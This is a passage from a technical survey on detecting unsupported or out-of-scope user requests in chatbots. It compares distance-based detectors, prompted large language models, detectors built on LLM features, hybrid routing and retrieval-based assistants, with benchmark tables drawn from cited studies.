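On related requests, the system with the extra class had an open F1 of 90.8 and the distance-based system 76.3, although Qian and colleagues describe the two as on par. Labelled examples are therefore worth collecting for unsupported requests that customers are known to make, such as reading a text message aloud. The distance-based system is better at catching topics that nobody anticipated.

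Their detector already combines the two to some extent. It stores the labelled unsupported requests alongside the known ones and lowers the confidence further when the nearest neighbour is an unsupported request. It caught 79.3 percent of unknown requests on average across all their data sets, and 54.9 percent on the queries from live chatbots in HINT3.

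## Do large language models make these detectors unnecessary?

The evidence so far suggests they do not. A large language model can reject unsupported requests without any training sentences, and on CLINC150 a recent one did so about as well as a fine-tuned encoder with a Mahalanobis detector. But each request takes about a second and costs money, and the model returns a label instead of a score that developers can threshold. Developers can also fit a detector to a large model's internal features, or use a cheap detector to find the doubtful sentences and send only those to the large model.

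### Prompting the model with the list of intents

A large language model is given a prompt containing the supported intents, an extra option such as "unknown", and the customer's sentence, and it writes one label. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), the prompt also includes earlier parts of the conversation, which a detector fitted to single sentences does not use.

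Early results with large language models were poor. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) compared a March 2023 version of ChatGPT with UniNL, the kNN detector with specially trained features. They gave ChatGPT the names of the known intents but no examples.

| Open F1 on BANKING77 | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 55.2 | 33.8 | 22.0 |
| UniNL | 93.0 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
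| Reject everything | 86 | 67 | 40 |

At all three ratios, ChatGPT scored below the rule that rejects every sentence. It caught 39 percent of unknown requests when the prompt contained about 19 intents and 16 percent when it contained about 58.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept 20 unknown intents and varied the number of known ones. Without examples, ChatGPT detected 73 percent of unknown requests with 5 known intents and 32 percent with 40. UniNL's detection rate fell only from 91 to 77 percent. Adding five example sentences per intent raised ChatGPT's rate to 89 percent with 5 known intents but left it at 33 percent with 40. The examples did help ChatGPT label known requests, so they seem to have made it more likely to choose a known intent.

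When the prompt listed all 150 CLINC150 intents, ChatGPT gave 8.5 percent of the test sentences a label that was not on the list, such as "math" for a question about prime numbers. A program that treats such labels as rejections would have correctly rejected that question.

In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) tested seven Claude and Mistral models on HINT3 and three collections of shopping queries. Each prompt included descriptions of the intents and similar training sentences. Mistral Large caught the most unknown requests, 64 percent on average, compared with 49 percent for a small fine-tuned classifier. Detection got worse as they added intents and when they merged several narrow intents into a broad one. Both changes hurt the large models more than the small classifier.

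*Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* compared prompting with trained boundaries on the same intent data. On BANKING77, with a quarter of the intents known, prompted Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reached 23.6 percent accuracy. A system that never rejects anything can reach about 25 percent there, so the model must have rejected few sentences. Fine-tuning it on the known intents raised accuracy only to 26.0 percent, probably because the training data never included the "unknown" answer. BERT with an ellipsoid around each intent reached 85.8 percent, and BERT with contrastive training and LOF reached 85.7 percent.

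#### A 2026 test

Newer models do much better. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, with a RoBERTa classifier that had an extra class for unknown requests. Haiku was given all 150 CLINC150 intents and no examples.

| CLINC150, percent | RoBERTa with an extra class | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known requests labelled correctly | 96.0 | 89.2 |
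| Unknown requests caught | 58.1 | 85.6 |
| Open F1 | 73.0 | 85.0 |
| Known requests rejected (calculated) | 0.2 | 3.5 |

The last row follows from the other figures and the test set of 4,500 known and 1,000 unknown sentences. RoBERTa hardly ever used its extra class, which partly explains why it caught so few unknown sentences. A detector with an adjustable threshold can be set to catch many more unknown requests while wrongly rejecting a few more known ones.

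Rodrigues and Vas did not run a post-hoc detector, so there is no direct comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5. Other studies suggest that the two approaches perform roughly equally well on this data set. In tests by Podolskiy and colleagues and by Chen, Yang and colleagues, fine-tuned RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance caught 88 to 95 percent of unknown sentences while rejecting 5 to 7 percent of known ones.

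Rodrigues and Vas did not test the harder case of hidden intents from a single domain. The poor BANKING77 results above come from older models, so current ones may do better.

The prompted model also gave the wrong known label to about 7 percent of known requests, compared with about 4 percent for RoBERTa. Small open models do worse still. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on known intents was 46.8 percent on CLINC150 and 38.8 percent on BANKING77.

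Prompting has a clear advantage when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150 into two imaginary apps with 75 intents each and trained RoBERTa on one of them. It scored 96.8 percent on that app and 0 on the other, because it could not output the other app's labels. Claude scored about 94 percent on both. A post-hoc detector would not have closed this gap, since it could only have rejected the second app's requests.

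### Fitting detectors to a large model's features

A large model also computes a feature vector for every sentence it reads, and developers can fit the same detectors to those vectors. Liu, Zhan and colleagues did this with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023). They kept half of CLINC150's 15 banking intents as known and hid the rest, then did the same with the travel intents.

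Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC on the banking intents of 89.6 percent with the smallest model and 95.1 percent with the largest. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest model to write the name of the correct intent. The table compares the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance with that of a score based on cosine similarity to known sentences.

| Examples per intent | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
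|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 90.5 | 50.0 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 86.3 | 96.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| 10 | 93.7 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| All | 95.8 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

Cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance are practically tied with all the data, but cosine is far ahead when examples are scarce. The main reason is that Mahalanobis distance needs a covariance estimate and cosine similarity does not. That estimate is unreliable here, as it was with RoBERTa. With one example per intent, the estimated spread is zero in every direction, so the Mahalanobis distance is uninformative. Liu and colleagues did not test shrinkage, which fixed this problem with RoBERTa, so their results show an advantage for cosine only over the plain Mahalanobis distance.

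#### Do crowded vectors matter?

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how widely the vectors spread out. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 sentences was 0.999 in RoBERTa and 0.473 in LLaMA. RoBERTa's vectors therefore crowd into a narrow cone, and they argue that cosine distance works well with LLaMA because its vectors are more spread out.

Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length 10 and a part of its own, at right angles to it, of length 0.3. Two sentences whose own parts are identical have a cosine of 1. If their own parts point in opposite directions, the cosine is still

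(100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09) = 0.998

The Mahalanobis distance subtracts the class mean, which removes the shared part. If crowding matters, then, it should favour Mahalanobis over cosine.

But crowding alone is a weak explanation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and in this example the cosine still ranks sentences by how well their own parts agree, though the scores fall in a very narrow range. Fine-tuning also removes much of the crowding, since Podolskiy and colleagues found that the class means of fine-tuned RoBERTa are almost at right angles.

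#### Are larger models' features better?

The evidence conflicts. On the banking intents with full training data, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 95.8 percent for Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned LLaMA and 82.1 percent on fine-tuned RoBERTa. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* reports that, with the same kind of boundary on BANKING77, the F1 over all classes was 77.8 for BERT, 73.8 for fine-tuned Llama 3 and 24.8 for Llama 3 without fine-tuning.

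The two studies used different measures and different numbers of known intents. Liu and colleagues extracted features from each sentence in a very short template, while the Llama 3 features came from the end of a long prompt that listed all the known intents. Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so they do not show how newer embedding models compare.

Arora and colleagues combined prompting with a detector that used the same model's features. They prompted Mistral 7B to assign each sentence to a known intent, with no "unknown" option. They then averaged the cosine similarity between the sentence's feature vector and those of the chosen intent's training sentences, and rejected the sentence if the average was too low.

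| HINT3 data set | Unknown caught, prompt alone | Unknown caught, with the check | Known labelled correctly, prompt alone | Known labelled correctly, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 46.5 | 71.5 | 84.2 | 76.7 |
| Curekart | 37.6 | 78.2 | 86.3 | 73.6 |
| Powerplay11 | 20.5 | 95.0 | 68.9 | 41.1 |

The check caught many more unknown requests in all three chatbots, but with it the Powerplay11 assistant handled well under half of its valid requests. Changing the threshold would shift the balance between catching unknown requests and handling valid ones, an adjustment that the prompt alone does not allow.

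### Delay, cost and a usable score

The table compares the approaches for one request. The figures come from Rodrigues and Vas, except for the Mistral 7B delay, which comes from Arora and colleagues.

| | Typical delay | Price per 1,000 requests | To add an intent | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa with a detector | 2.4 ms, plus the detector | None beyond the hardware | Retrain the classifier | Graded score |
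| Detector on Mistral 7B's features | About 300 ms | None beyond the hardware | Store new example vectors | Graded score |
| Prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 | 981 ms | $0.25 | Add a line to the prompt | Label |

The detector adds very little to RoBERTa's delay, whereas one in twenty of Claude's replies took more than 1.8 seconds. Rodrigues and Vas consider half a second the limit for natural conversation. The price matters less for a small assistant, since a million requests would cost $250.

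The number of intents no longer strictly limits prompting. Wang and colleagues could fit example sentences for at most 40 intents into ChatGPT's prompt, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 150 intent names. Longer lists can still reduce accuracy, and including examples for every intent makes prompts more expensive.

A label gives the developer only one balance between missed unknown requests and wrongly rejected known ones. It also makes AUROC hard to compare. Arora and colleagues could only score black-box models as 0 or 1, depending on whether they rejected the sentence. If such a model catches a share r of unknown sentences and rejects a share f of known ones, its AUROC is

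(1 + r − f) / 2

For Claude Haiku 4.5 on CLINC150 this gives about 91 percent, compared with 98.4 percent for RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance. These figures overstate the difference between the two methods, because a graded score can also rank sentences that receive the same label.

If a model's word probabilities are available, developers can use them as a score. Liu and colleagues used the probability of the first word piece of each intent name. On the banking intents, the highest of these probabilities had an AUROC of 72.0 percent before fine-tuning and 93.6 percent after, both lower than the cosine score on the same features. Ganesh and colleagues studied confidence on only one data set, which has short labels, because the models more often gave answers outside the list of valid labels on the others.

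Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, also regard direct calls to a large model as hard to calibrate. They instead compare simple statistics of the model's internal features with those of each class. This method gave better uncertainty estimates than trained classifiers on prompts that mixed several tasks, but the classes were broad, such as mathematics and code, rather than customer intents.

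### Sending only the doubtful sentences

A hybrid system uses the fast classifier for most requests and calls the large model only when the classifier's prediction seems uncertain. Arora and colleagues ran each sentence through a small classifier up to 20 times with dropout on, and sent it to the large model if the predicted labels differed. On the five data sets where training and test queries came from the same source, the average F1 was 69.8 for the classifier, 76.0 for Claude 3 Haiku and 74.0 for the hybrid. The hybrid took 55 percent as long as Claude.

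On the sixth data set, whose queries came from a different source than the training data, the hybrid gained much less. It scored 48.5, compared with 45.9 for the classifier and 61.9 for Claude. The classifier must have given consistent but wrong labels to many unfamiliar queries, so those queries never reached Claude. This weakness of relying on a classifier's own confidence is a reason to use a feature-based detector instead.

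UDRIL, the method in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, uses a detector to decide when to call a large language model. It summarises the training vectors of a small DistilBERT classifier as a set of typical patterns and measures how badly those patterns reconstruct a new sentence's vector. If the error exceeds a threshold, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chooses among the classifier's three most likely intents and "out of scope". The prompt therefore stays short however many intents the assistant has.

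The researchers fine-tuned Llama on five sentences per intent. To teach it to reject unknown requests, they also showed it each sentence with three wrong intents and "out of scope" as the correct answer, so they needed no real examples of such requests. The table gives F1 on the three HINT3 data sets and on 6,492 messages from the researchers' deployed assistant.

| Sentences sent to Llama | HINT3, fine-tuned | HINT3, not fine-tuned | Own assistant, fine-tuned | Own assistant, not fine-tuned |
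|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 72.2 | 60.7 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| Moderate number | 75.2 | 62.4 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Many | 76.1 | 62.8 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| All | 75.7 | 62.3 | 85.0 | 74.8 |

Sending every sentence to Llama was never the best setting. On the deployed assistant, sending more sentences to the Llama model that had not been fine-tuned made the results worse, because its answers replaced those of a classifier that was usually right.

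The detector also limits what the large model can catch. At the strictest setting, 30 percent of Curekart's unknown requests kept a known label because they never reached Llama, compared with 4 percent at the loosest. Using entropy or energy as the routing score gave similar but somewhat worse results.

#### What a hybrid could save

If 50 of 1,000 requests are unknown, a RoBERTa classifier with a Mahalanobis detector set to catch 95 percent of unknown requests would flag about 47 unknown requests and 65 known ones, based on Podolskiy and colleagues' CLINC150 tests. Used alone, the detector would reject all 112, and only 42 percent of its rejections would be correct.

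Suppose instead that the 112 flagged requests go to Claude Haiku 4.5, with the error rates from Rodrigues and Vas. Claude would catch about 41 of the 50 unknown requests and wrongly reject 2 known ones. The flagged known requests are harder than average, so a more cautious guess is that Claude would reject a quarter of them, about 16. Even then, 72 percent of the rejections would be correct.

The hybrid system would make 112 calls to the large model instead of 1,000, which cuts the price by 89 percent and the average delay to about 0.1 seconds. Customers whose requests it flags would still wait about a second. This estimate combines figures from separate studies, but it shows why the hybrid suits an assistant that rarely receives unknown requests.

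### Assistants that answer from documents

Many assistants now search a collection of documents for relevant passages and have a large language model write an answer from them, instead of choosing from a list of intents. For these assistants, an unknown request is a question that the documents cannot answer.

Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested detectors for questions outside an assistant's subject. They covered 16 subject areas, including vaccine questions from a COVID-19 chatbot and a collection on substance use. They turned each question into a 768-number vector with a pretrained sentence encoder. In each test, half of the questions came from the assistant's subject and half from other subjects. Their method keeps only the principal components that best separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then trains a classifier on examples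 of both. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a support vector machine as the trained classifier.

| | COVID-19 | Substance use | StackExchange | MS MARCO (web search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.0 | 80.0 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| kNN distance | 97.6 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Trained classifier | 97.6 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 93.5 |

kNN distance matched the trained classifier almost everywhere, although it needs no unanswerable examples. Mahalanobis distance was equally good except on substance use. These tests are fairly easy, because a question from another subject is usually a remote one.

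The detectors did worse on 201 hostile messages that users of the forum 4chan sent to the COVID-19 chatbot. Mahalanobis distance scored 76.1 percent and kNN distance 70.6 percent. Three other methods scored the same 76.6 percent, which suggests that they rejected everything and that 154 of the 201 messages were unanswerable. If so, rejecting every message would have scored higher than either distance.

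Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also compared GPT-4o, prompted to judge each question, with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of normal distributions. They fitted the mixture to COVID-19 questions and to attacks written by a language model, then tested both systems on 150 COVID-19 questions and 150 messages from 4chan.

| | Gaussian mixture | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 questions accepted | 134 of 150 | 126 of 150 |
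| 4chan messages rejected | 48 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Correct overall | 182 of 300 | 215 of 300 |

The researchers call the two systems' overall accuracy comparable, but GPT-4o caught nearly twice as many of the 4chan messages. Some of the messages it accepted may have been answerable, since the team found answerable questions when labelling the other sample by hand. Some of the mixture model's misses may also have been answerable, because the assistant's answers to them scored higher for relevance than its answers to the messages the mixture model rejected.

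GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds per question. Mahalanobis distance took 0.7 milliseconds and kNN distance took 0.03 milliseconds, not counting the time to compute the vector, which the assistant needs for its document search anyway. The 300-question test did not include either distance, so it does not show how their accuracy compares with GPT-4o's.
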